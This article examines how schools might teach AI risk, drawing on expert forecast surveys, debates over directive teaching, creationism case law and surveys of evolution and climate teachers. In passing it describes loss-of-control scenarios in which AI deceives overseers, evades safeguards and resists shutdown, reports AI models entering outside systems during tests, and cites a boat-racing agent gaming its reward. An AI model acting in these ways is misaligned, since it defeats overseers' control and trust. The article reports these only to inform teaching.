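# Teaching AI risk in schools and universities: lessons from climate change and evolution education

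## Teaching AI risk and the comparison with climate change and evolution

AI risk means the possible harms of artificial intelligence, from errors and bias in current systems to misuse and the loss of human control over advanced ones. AI safety is the study and practice of preventing those harms, and many courses with that name deal mainly with the most severe ones. Some schools and universities already teach the subject, although AI researchers disagree about how large the danger is. Teachers of evolution and climate change have long taught material that some families reject, that can conflict with a pupil's religion or politics, or that frightens people, and education researchers have studied the results. How much of their research applies to AI depends on how similar the three subjects are.

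### The alarm of autumn 2026

The question reached ordinary schools in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

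A CNN report by Shammas (2026), *Parents confront a new fear*, begins with Molly Kinder, who came across the warnings on social media while walking home from her children's elementary school and stopped in the street. In the trade newspaper Education Week, Klein (2026) suggested in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?* that the headlines might lead schools to pause and review the technology more carefully. Opinion writers worried about overreaction. In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) feared that people absorbed in what might go wrong would stop noticing what was going right. Casap argued in October, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, that blanket bans on classroom AI could deprive pupils of early help with reading. In *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, Renteria compared such bans to abstinence-only sex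 education, arguing that students will use AI anyway.

Much of this argument is about whether pupils should use AI in class. Even a school that bans all chatbots has to decide what to tell a pupil who asks whether AI will kill everyone.

### Three groups of harm

A useful answer starts by separating the harms, because the evidence for them differs in kind.

Present harms come from AI systems already in use. For example, a program that screens job applications may rank women lower because it learned from the records of a firm that mostly hired men. This can happen without anyone intending it, and researchers can measure it by running applications that differ only in the applicant's gender through the program.

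Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. The standard example is someone who uses an AI system to design a biological weapon they could not have designed alone. Testers can check directly what a system will help with, but estimates of who would try to misuse it are guesswork.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Researchers have in mind a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself, evades safeguards and resists shutdown, according to Axios. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not do this, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The case for worrying about it therefore rests on arguments and forecasts about future systems, and on whatever the behaviour of present systems suggests about them.

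### How far experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute carried out the newest large survey of expert opinion in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a standing panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. One question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert put it at 10%. The estimates for the years up to 2030 were 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

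Part of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is comes from disagreement about how fast it will progress. Forecasters on both sides accepted that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and force protective action before a larger one could happen.

The experts thought smaller harms were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%. The public gave 35%, which doesn't fit the assumption that ordinary people are more alarmed than experts. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the likely causes, which are closer to misuse and present harms than to a machine revolt.

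A median does not show how much forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced this panel, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement among experts.

The figures the press cites most often are older. They come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in October 2023. One version of their question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

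Both numbers are correct. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. If ten people answered 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%, the median would be 5%, and it would still be 5% if the highest answer were 99%. The mean would be 15.9%, mostly because of the three highest answers. A gap like the one in the 2023 survey therefore suggests that most respondents gave low estimates and a minority gave very high ones. If a teacher quotes only the 5%, students won't learn about that minority. Quoting only the 16% makes the typical researcher seem about three times as worried as they were.

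Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey, criticized it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that the questions named no mechanism by which extinction would happen, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way. Grace replied that it is important to know where most researchers stand. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

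A smaller survey, reported in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of belief that may help explain why the estimates diverge. It covered 111 AI professionals, about a tenth of those invited. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. It is coherent to believe that the danger is real and that people exaggerate it, but a class debate with two sides would leave no room for that position.

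Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at under 0.01%. Some of that gap may come from differing definitions, since "doom" sometimes means extinction and sometimes permanent disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios.

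Pupils can also get an estimate of the risk by asking a chatbot. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. A curious fourteen-year-old is likely to see a chatbot's answer, though it is weak evidence about the risk because the models were trained on text in which people were already arguing about it.

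### Three kinds of dispute

People call evolution, climate change and AI risk "controversial", which can mean at least three things. Experts may disagree about the facts. The public may disagree about the facts, whether or not experts do. Or people may agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, because they weigh costs, freedoms and risks differently.

| | Evolution | Human-caused warming | AI risk |
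|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, on the facts | Agree that living species share ancestors | Agree that human emissions are warming the planet | Disagree widely on the chance of catastrophe |
| Public, on the facts | Divided, often along religious lines | Divided, often along political lines | Divided, with camps still forming |
| Values and policy | What schools should teach, and the place of religion in them | How fast to cut emissions, and who pays | Whether to slow, restrict or ban advanced AI |

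Public opinion is the least certain entry in the AI column. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did, according to Kestin and Soares. Neither survey measures opinion after September 2026. Field observes that the online debate is starting to become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. It is unknown whether this will develop into something like the party divide over climate.

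People can accept the same climate science and still disagree about what to do. With AI, experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of a hundred, yet Grace and colleagues found broad support among them for giving more priority to research that reduces the risks. That agreement is limited. When Field asked when people should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", there was little consensus. Even a shared estimate of the risk would not settle what to do. Axios points out that inside a laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

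### The main limit of the comparison

Experts agree on the central facts of evolution and human-caused warming, which part of the public disputes, while experts on AI disagree among themselves about the size of its risk. Climate scientists also argue about quantities, such as how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, but decades of measurement have narrowed the range of plausible answers. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from near zero to near certainty, and such an event has no precedent.

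A biology teacher who gives creationism half the lesson creates a false balance, meaning equal weight for two positions when evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. But a teacher who presents both high and low estimates of the probability of extinction from AI describes the field accurately. The corresponding mistake in an AI course would be to present one camp's figure as the view of experts in general. Teachers can still use a weight-of-evidence statement, a description of how expert opinion is distributed, but for AI catastrophe it has to include the range of expert views.

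Researchers on climate teaching can reasonably judge success by whether students moved towards the answer that scientists accept. There is no accepted answer for the probability of AI catastrophe, so raising or lowering students' estimates doesn't show that a course taught them well. Findings about fear, or about pupils who feel that a lesson attacks their identity, should apply more easily to AI teaching because they depend less on whether experts agree, though this is an inference that only studies of AI teaching can confirm.

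### What different kinds of study can show

Research on teaching comes in four main designs, and they support claims of very different strength.

A randomized experiment assigns treatments by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in respects nobody measured. A later difference between them therefore comes from either the treatment or luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck would produce. Grace and colleagues included such an experiment in their survey. They asked a random half of their respondents how likely AI was to reach a milestone by certain years, and the other half in which year it would reach the milestone with a certain probability. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents put the 50% probability 34 years away with the first wording and 17 years away with the second. Because wording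 alone can change answers this much, it is risky to measure a course by a single survey question. Classroom experiments are usually limited in scale, because researchers can assign pupils at random to a reading or a lesson far more easily than to years of different schooling.

A natural experiment uses a change that was not made for research. If one state adds evolution to its curriculum and a neighbouring state does not, researchers can compare pupils who left school before and after the change, then subtract the difference between the same groups in the neighbouring state. The remainder is the estimated effect of the new curriculum. This method can measure the effects of years of real teaching, including those in adult life, but it assumes that the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the first state was already becoming less religious faster than its neighbour,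 the estimate is wrong.

Kestin and Soares surveyed audience members before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026, with no control group. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk and then answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard only a little about the subject had the largest increases, both in their estimates (12 points) and in their confidence in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

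The event itself is the obvious cause of the change, since news, other classes and growing older are weak explanations for a shift over a single evening. Over a semester, any of these could change students' views, and a study would need a comparison group to rule them out. But people may have given the answer they thought was expected, and 40 of those who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began with a median estimate ten times that of the researchers in 2023. Because of this selection, the result is a poor guide to how pupils in a compulsory class would respond. For teachers, the rise in newcomers' confidence may matter more than the rise in their estimates, because after about an hour they felt surer about a question on which specialists still disagree widely.

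A one-time survey can show what a group believes and which beliefs go together, but it cannot show what caused them. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments while those who find the subject silly don't read about it. Both explanations predict the same survey result, so a course designer cannot use it to determine whether teaching the arguments would make students more concerned.

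## Which claims to teach as settled and which as open

Teachers have to decide whether to teach each claim about AI as true or let students judge it for themselves. Teaching is directive if it aims to get students to accept a particular answer, and non-directive if it leaves the answer open. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) points out that non-directive teaching still has aims. A teacher can want students to understand a political theory, and to care whether it is true, without wanting them to accept it.

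### Three tests for an open question

The simplest test is behavioural and counts a question as open if people disagree about it, but this leaves too much open. The test does spare teachers from judging the evidence, and no family can complain that the school ignored its view. But some people deny that the Holocaust happened, so a history teacher who applied the test would have to teach even that as open. A defender can reply that a handful of deniers is too few, but then has to say how many would be enough, and evolution would still be open wherever many families reject it. Requiring the disagreement to be reasonable would make this a different test, because the number of people who disagree would no longer matter.

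In 1981 Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, proposed that a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Michael Hand called this the epistemic criterion in 2008 and defended it as a rule for teachers. He argued that they should teach what is known to be true as true, correct what is known to be false, and present views with enough support to be taken seriously without steering students toward any of them.

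Hand's argument for teaching settled matters as settled goes roughly like this:

1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. Thinking rationally means letting evidence and argument decide what to believe.
3. If a teacher stays neutral on a question that the evidence has answered, just because people disagree about it, students will conclude that agreement is what justifies a belief.
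4. So teachers should teach answered questions as answered.

Hand has a separate argument for leaving the other questions open. If the evidence is inconclusive, showing it to students won't be enough to make them believe the claim. A teacher who persuades them anyway must have used something other than evidence, and Hand calls that indoctrination unless the students see the teacher as an authority on the subject.

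Both arguments have problems. Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, deny that neutrality gives students the wrong idea about evidence. When a maths teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer, nobody concludes that it has none. Tillson agrees, though it would be wrong for a teacher never to check the students' answers. Tillson also rejects the indoctrination argument, because evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, and a teacher could honestly use such evidence to persuade a student. Hand still defends the criterion, most recently in *Revisited* (2026).

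Tillson keeps the criterion for claims where being wrong is harmful, but gives a different reason for it. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, they would have a duty to spread the word without waiting for smokers to ask. Tillson thinks teachers have a similar duty, but he would have them wait until the relevant experts agree before teaching a claim as true.

This requirement also helps with the practical objection that teachers can't judge what is contrary to reason in fields they haven't studied. Maughn Gregory would have teachers direct only the procedure of a discussion. As the teachers' magazine Tes describes his approach, the teacher supplies arguments and evidence on both sides, keeps the discussion rational, and trusts students to reach the most rational conclusion. Tillson replies that this would be even harder for teachers, who would have to be experts in weighing evidence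 on every subject. Deferring to experts is easier, just as a person can learn from a good encyclopaedia that Everest is higher than K2 without measuring either. Deference gives a clear answer on evolution and human-caused warming, but experts don't agree about AI catastrophe, which is enough to classify that question as open.

The political test starts from the fact that the state compels children to attend school. If the state should not take sides between citizens' reasonable views of how to live, its schools may teach as right only what public values, such as equal rights and free speech, already support. Under this test, schools can teach that racism is wrong but should treat whether eating meat is wrong as an open question. The main objection is that public values do not establish facts. Equal rights have no bearing on whether vaccines cause autism, so a strict version of the test would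 leave that question open too. Defenders can reply that the test applies only to moral and political questions.

Some liberal philosophers go further and would let schools teach even well-supported claims only within limits that politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023) that this position either has absurd consequences or must undermine itself to avoid them. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel applied the tests to conspiracy theories and found that the behavioural and political tests fail. Bezalel considers the epistemic test necessary but not sufficient, and would have teachers also cultivate virtues in their students.

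### How questions change status

In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy draw on a large study of political discussion in high schools. They separate empirical questions from policy questions, and for policy they use a version of the political test, under which a question is open if it is actively debated in public life, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. Hess told the education magazine Kappan that settled issues are those with "broad-based agreement that a particular decision is well-warranted". She thinks it would be a problem to teach an open policy question as if it had a definitive answer, but she and McAvoy told Michigan Public (2015) that schools should teach settled issues as settled.

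The status of a question can change. Whether women should vote was once an open question in American politics, and no school should now present it as one. Hess calls an issue "tipping" when it is moving from open to settled, or back. Same-sex marriage was tipping in the United States when the book came out. In a class debate about it, a gay student might also have to listen to classmates argue over his or her rights. Jordan (2021), a history teacher who summarizes the chapter, describes a dilemma between teaching authentic controversies and keeping a classroom fair and welcoming to everyone.

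Empirical questions, by contrast, should change status because the evidence has changed, though usually after a delay. Tillson notes that Darwin's account of evolution may already have counted as knowledge while experts were still divided over it, so a school that waited for consensus would have taught a true theory as merely possible for some years. The same could be happening with AI. Someone with a very high or very low estimate of the risk may turn out to have been right, and for good reasons. But schools can't reliably identify that person in advance, so the delay seems worth accepting.

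### Whether teachers should disclose their views

Students who hear both sides often ask what the teacher thinks. Hess and McAvoy found that discussion can work well whether or not teachers answer, according to *More Politics in the Classroom*, an article from AASA, the American association of school superintendents. Sharing an opinion sometimes closes off discussion and sometimes adds a missing view. The article leaves the choice to teachers' professional judgement, provided they don't dominate the discussion.

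Teachers can disclose a view without teaching it directively, but the wording matters. Tillson compares "Jesus is the son of God", "we believe that Jesus is the son of God" and "I believe that Jesus is the son of God". A teacher who says "I believe" is mainly reporting their own belief, while one who says "we believe" is telling the class what it is supposed to think. Teachers can also steer students without stating any view, by nodding at one student's answer and raising an eyebrow at another's.

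Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher openly endorses a position, gives the reasons and asks students to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson thinks this is fine for some questions but not as a general method. If teachers use the same tone for the existence of dinosaurs and for the theory that an asteroid killed them, students can't tell that one is much more certain than the other. AI lessons have the same problem, since a teacher may go from a documented incident to a forecast of extinction within a minute. If a student asks how likely extinction is, the teacher can say, "I'd guess about 5%, and plenty of people who know more than I do would say 1% or 30%," but 5% would not be acceptable as the correct answer on a test.

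### What the law permits

American courts have dealt with these questions mainly in cases about creationism. A 1928 Arkansas law made it a crime to teach human evolution in state-supported schools. Susan Epperson, a biology teacher in Little Rock, challenged it after her school adopted a textbook with a chapter on evolution. In *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), the US Supreme Court struck the law down because the state was trying to suppress a theory for conflicting with a literal reading of the Bible.

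Louisiana then required any school that taught either evolution or "creation science" to teach the other, though schools did not have to teach either. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) the Supreme Court struck down this law too, finding that its primary purpose was to advance a religious doctrine. Under the ruling, states may still require scientific critiques of prevailing theories, and schools may teach a variety of scientific theories about human origins if the purpose is clearly secular. In 2022 the Court abandoned the three-part test for laws touching religion that it had relied on in *Edwards*, but it did not overrule the decision.

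In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, ordered teachers to read ninth-graders a statement that evolution "is not a fact" and has gaps. The statement also referred students to a book on intelligent design, the idea that an intelligent agent designed living things, and encouraged them to keep an open mind. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005) a federal judge found that intelligent design is not science and that the board's real purpose was religious. He barred the district from keeping the policy and from requiring teachers to disparage evolution. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind courts elsewhere.

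Later laws permit criticism of evolution without requiring it. The *Louisiana Science Education Act* (2008) lets teachers who have covered the standard textbook add other materials to help students "understand, analyze, critique, and review scientific theories". Its examples include evolution and global warming. Local boards must permit the materials, the state board can prohibit them, and the law is not to be read as promoting religious doctrine. Section 49-6-1030 of the Tennessee code, as printed by FindLaw, protects teachers who help students review the "scientific strengths and scientific weaknesses" of theories in their course. In West Virginia, school authorities may not stop teachers from discussing scientific theories of how life or the universe began. The law's sponsor said it would protect the teaching of intelligent design (Branch 2024, *West Virginia's former "intelligent design"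 bill becomes law*), but *Kitzmiller* makes that doubtful. These laws apply the language of critical thinking to questions that would count as settled under the epistemic criterion.

A 2026 Oklahoma bill went further, covering the strengths and weaknesses of "existing theories, issues, and subjects which may be controversial", which would presumably have included AI risk. It passed a senate committee 7–4 and then died (Branch 2026, *"Strengths and weaknesses" bill dies in Oklahoma*).

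The creationism rulings rest on the constitutional ban on establishing a religion, so they would probably not stop a state from forbidding lessons on human extinction from AI, or from requiring alarming ones, unless the state's purpose was religious.

England's rules are about politics, and they apply to AI more directly. Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* forbids the promotion of partisan political views in state schools, and section 407 requires reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of political issues. Independent schools have similar duties. In *Dimmock* (2007), a case about the government's plan to send Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools, the court took "partisan" to mean one-sided and balance to mean a "fair and dispassionate" approach. Balance does not require equal time. Under the government's guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*,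 the facts of climate change are not a political issue and teachers need not present denials of them, but possible solutions may be political. Teachers may share their own political opinions if they are confident that doing so will not amount to promoting those opinions, but they should not present them as fact.

The guidance counts campaigns to change a company's practices as political issues, so a campaign for AI companies to stop training larger models would fall under the duty of balance even if no party had a policy on it. A school could invite the campaigners to speak, as long as pupils learned that others disagree, but could not let them collect pupils' signatures for a petition. The guidance does not cover universities. When it first appeared, critics warned that it could discourage schools from teaching some issues at all, according to Whittaker's *Political impartiality guidance*.

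### Six claims about AI

The table applies the three tests to six claims an AI course might include. It uses the milder version of the political test, which applies only to questions about what people should do.

| Claim | Behavioural test | Political test | Epistemic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models have broken into real outside systems during tests | Settled, unless many people deny it | No verdict | Settled |
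| AI systems make biased errors | Settled, unless many people deny it | No verdict | Settled |
| Training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend | Settled, unless many people deny it | No verdict | Settled |
| The chance that AI causes human extinction exceeds 10% | Open | No verdict | Open |
| Superhuman AI will arrive within ten years | Open | No verdict | Open |
| Developers should pause the development of advanced AI | Open | Open | Open |

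Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. These break-ins can be taught as settled, since companies have little reason to invent such embarrassing events. The lesson should also include the circumstances. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. What the break-ins imply about future systems is still open.

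Teachers can teach as settled that AI systems make biased errors, because researchers can measure these errors directly, as with the hiring program that ranks women lower. How common they are depends on the system, and people disagree about what counts as fair treatment.

A single clear case is enough to prove that training can produce behaviour the designers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. This case shows that training can go wrong, but not that the result will be catastrophic in a more capable system.

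Informed people disagree about whether the risk of human extinction from AI is above or below 10%, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. The philosopher of education Emily Robertson reserves the term "maximum controversy" for cases where experts disagree and the public also has a stake and strong feelings, as the U.S. Intellectual History Blog explains. Extinction from AI fits that description. Teachers can still teach the distribution of the estimates as settled. They should mark a student down for writing that all experts put the risk above 10%, but not for putting it at 2% and giving reasons.

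A claim about superhuman AI needs a definition and a date before anyone can discuss it usefully. Respondents in the same 2023 survey gave very different dates depending on how the researchers worded the question. The claim that AI will beat the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2036, for example, is open now and will probably be settled in 2037. Teaching materials that say only "within ten years" will go out of date without anyone noticing.

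Whether to pause AI development is an open question by all three tests. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may still oppose a pause because they expect less careful developers to carry on, while someone who puts it at 1% may want one because even that seems too high. Better forecasts would narrow the disagreement, but people would still have to weigh the risk against medical advances that a pause might delay.

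The tests differ most clearly on the break-ins. If many parents came to believe that the companies had staged them for publicity, the behavioural test would classify the question as open, although the evidence had not changed. If a frightening film convinced nearly everyone that the risk of extinction exceeds 10%, the same test would classify that question as settled, again without new evidence. The political test is useful only for the pause, and a stricter version that also covered facts would make all six claims open, including the boat race. For a course on AI risk, the epistemic criterion works best, with expert agreement as the usual sign that a question is settled.

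### Inaction and indoctrination

People who take the danger seriously may object that calling extinction an open question favours inaction. Students may conclude that nobody knows, so nothing needs doing, and AI development will continue while they make up their minds. Tobacco companies set a precedent by spending decades telling the public that the science on smoking was unsettled.

It is a mistake to conclude that nothing should be done about a risk because claims about it are still open, and teachers can say so. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Even for slow AI progress, the median expert's estimate was a 2% chance of losing over a tenth of the world's population by 2100. With eight billion people, a 2% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected toll of 16 million. A student may reject that way of counting but has to argue against it, and pointing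 out that the catastrophe is unlikely is not enough. How likely a disaster must be to justify precautions is a separate question that deserves its own lesson. Whether students make the mistake anyway is an empirical question, and experiments on false balance have some bearing on it.

Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is an open question, but that doesn't justify leaving it out of the curriculum. Hand has argued that schools should teach religious claims non-directively to everyone, because some of them are well enough supported to deserve serious thought, make a practical difference to people's lives, and need distinctive kinds of evidence to assess. The possibility of AI catastrophe seems to meet the same conditions.

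The opposite objection is that teaching children to expect catastrophe is indoctrination. It doesn't apply to lessons on the break-ins or the boat race, because the evidence supports what the teacher says. Those lessons may still frighten some pupils, which affects how to teach them. The objection is stronger against a teacher who tries to convince a class that the chance of extinction exceeds 10%. Even that need not be indoctrination if Tillson is right, because the teacher might persuade students with honest arguments. It would still be wrong, because the students would leave with more confidence than the evidence supports. Newcomers at the Harvard event also left feeling more certain.

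How serious this is depends on the students' age and whether they chose the course. In *Edwards*, the US Supreme Court noted that school pupils are impressionable and have to attend, and that undue influence is much less of a concern with college students who choose a course. A professor who argues for a high estimate of the risk in an elective seminar, where students can argue back or drop the class, raises much less concern than a teacher who does the same with thirteen-year-olds. The same restraint applies to a teacher who wants to calm a class by saying that extinction from AI is science fiction, since that is also directive teaching of an open question.

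## What schools and universities actually teach

Teachers may not teach a claim as settled even when it is classified that way. Scientific evidence and court rulings have supported teaching evolution for decades, yet many American biology teachers still avoid telling their classes that it is established science. National surveys of biology teachers and of teachers who cover climate change show how they handle subjects they expect to cause trouble.

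### Surveys of biology and climate teaching

Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer, political scientists at Pennsylvania State University, surveyed 926 public high school biology teachers in 2007. Their best-known finding, from *Defeating creationism in the courtroom, but not in the classroom* (2011), is that 60% of the teachers advocated neither evolutionary biology nor a nonscientific alternative. In *An Evolving Controversy* (2012), they counted teachers as advocates of evolution only if they emphasized the consensus that evolution is a fact, used evolution as the unifying theme of the course, and rejected the idea that an excellent biology course could leave it out. Only 28% met all three criteria. Another 13% advocated creationism, which meant spending at least an hour of class time on creationism or intelligent design and presenting it as scientifically valid. Berkman and Plutzer call the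 60% who fit neither group the "cautious middle".

About 85% of teachers in the cautious middle accepted evolution themselves, but they taught it in ways meant to avoid conflict. Some taught only microevolution, meaning change within a species, and left out how one species gives rise to another. A teacher in California found that students were less offended when she began with cells rather than primates or fossils. A teacher in New York opened the unit by telling students that they did not have to believe in evolution, only understand it well enough for the state exam. Others told students to look at the evidence and decide for themselves. Berkman and Plutzer object that ten or fifteen hours of class do not equip anyone to judge thousands of research papers.

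Letting students make up their own minds suits an open question but not a settled one. Visitors to an AI class might not be able to tell whether a teacher was leaving a question open on principle or just avoiding an argument. They would have to see whether the teacher also left open a settled question, such as whether AI systems make biased errors.

Plutzer, Branch and Reid (2020), in *Teaching evolution in U.S. public schools*, repeated the survey in 2019 with the same sampling method and most of the same questions. They received answers from 752 teachers, a response rate of 40%. This time they sorted teachers by the messages they said they emphasized, because the old middle group had combined teachers who did very different things. They also applied the new categories to the 2007 answers, so the two years are comparable. The famous 60% comes from the old categories, so it can't be compared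 with any figure from 2019.

The teaching of evolution had improved. Two-thirds of teachers emphasized only the scientific consensus, up from half, and average time spent on human evolution had risen from 4.1 to 7.7 class hours. Teachers were describing their own lessons, so some of the change may be in what they are willing to admit. Branch and Reid work for the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for the teaching of evolution and climate change, though it would have had little reason to exaggerate progress.

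*Climate confusion among U.S. teachers*, by Plutzer, McCaffrey and colleagues, reports the first nationally representative survey of climate change teaching, conducted in the 2014–15 school year. The survey sampled 5,000 science teachers and received answers from 1,500, in all 50 states. Three in four spent at least an hour on climate change, though the median teacher spent only one or two. Almost a third of those who taught the subject emphasized both that scientists agree recent warming comes mainly from greenhouse gases released by burning fossil fuels and that many scientists think the warming is probably natural.

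| Message emphasized | Evolution, 2007 | Evolution, 2019 | Climate change, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus only | 51% | 67% | 54% |
| Both the consensus and the alternative | 23% | 12% | 31% |
| Neither | 18% | 15% | 5% |
| The alternative only | 9% | 6% | 10% |

The climate column leaves out teachers who spent less than an hour on the subject, which partly explains why so few emphasized neither message.

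There is little newer national data. *Teaching evolution in U.S. public middle schools* (Branch, Reid and Plutzer, 2021) used answers from 678 middle school teachers, but these came from the same 2019 project. In 2026 the National Center for Science Education still stated on its website that 33% of high school biology teachers do not unequivocally acknowledge the consensus on evolution, and that 40% of middle and high school teachers teach climate change inaccurately. Both figures match the surveys in the table. They may not describe classrooms today, especially for climate change, where the data are more than ten years old.

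### Knowledge, beliefs and complaints

The researchers looked at whether teachers hedge because they know too little about the subject, doubt the science themselves, or fear complaints.

Teachers who know more about evolution tend to teach it more confidently. In 2007, over half of the teachers who advocated evolution had taken a college course devoted to it, compared with about a third of other teachers. Of the advocates, 82% rated their own knowledge of the evidence as above average or exceptional, while only about half of the other teachers did. Berkman and Plutzer think that knowledge gives teachers the confidence to face an angry parent. They acknowledge that people who reject evolution are less likely to choose a course on it, so the figures cannot show how much the course itself changed anyone's teaching.

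Many teachers did not know what scientists think about climate change. When the survey asked what proportion of climate scientists believe that human activity causes most of the warming, only 30% of middle school and 45% of high school teachers chose the correct answer, "81 to 100%". Even among teachers who believed that humans were the main cause, barely half chose it. A teacher who thinks that a quarter of climate scientists disagree may well present both sides out of fairness.

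Teachers' personal views matter too. In the climate survey, a question about political ideology predicted how teachers presented the subject better than any measure of their education or knowledge did. The teachers most willing to teach "both sides" tended to agree that the government has no business protecting people from themselves. Plutzer and colleagues concluded that more science training might not improve how conservative teachers taught climate change, and could even harden their opposition if it ignored the conflict with their values.

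Teachers' beliefs about human origins better explain why some endorse only evolution or only creationism than why others hedge. In 2019, 60% of teachers who presented only creationism as valid held creationist beliefs about human origins, compared with 25% of those who avoided both messages and 12% of those who sent mixed messages. Most teachers who hedge therefore don't personally believe in creationism, and training has a better chance of influencing them. About 77% of teachers who had taken at least one professional development course on evolution presented it only as settled science, compared with 65% of those who had taken none, though keen teachers may have been more likely to sign up.

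About half of teachers worry about parents complaining over climate lessons, according to a 2023 report in Education Week, but only 4.4% of teachers in the climate survey reported overt pressure not to teach the subject, from parents, community leaders or school administrators. More of them, 6.1%, reported pressure to teach it. The Education Week report also cites a poll in which more than 80% of American parents supported teaching the subject. The surveys used different questions several years apart, and a teacher who avoids the subject gives parents nothing to complain about, but the gap is so large that many teachers probably overestimate the risk of complaints. A head teacher could help by finding out what parents at the school think.

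The two evolution surveys also allow a rough test of whether official standards change teaching. By 2019, twenty states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Next Generation Science Standards, which give evolution a central place in biology. The share of teachers presenting evolution only as settled science rose from 50% to 69% in those states, and from 53% to 66% in states whose standards had a different basis. The estimated effect of the standards is the difference between the two increases, about 6 percentage points. With only 211 to 333 teachers in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The standards may also have influenced textbooks sold in every state, in which case the comparison understates their effect.

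Veteran teachers account for much of the improvement. In 2019, 67% of those who had already been teaching in 2007 presented evolution only as settled science, almost the same share as among newer teachers. Some creationist teachers may have retired, but retirement alone is unlikely to explain so large an improvement, which suggests that many teachers changed how they taught.

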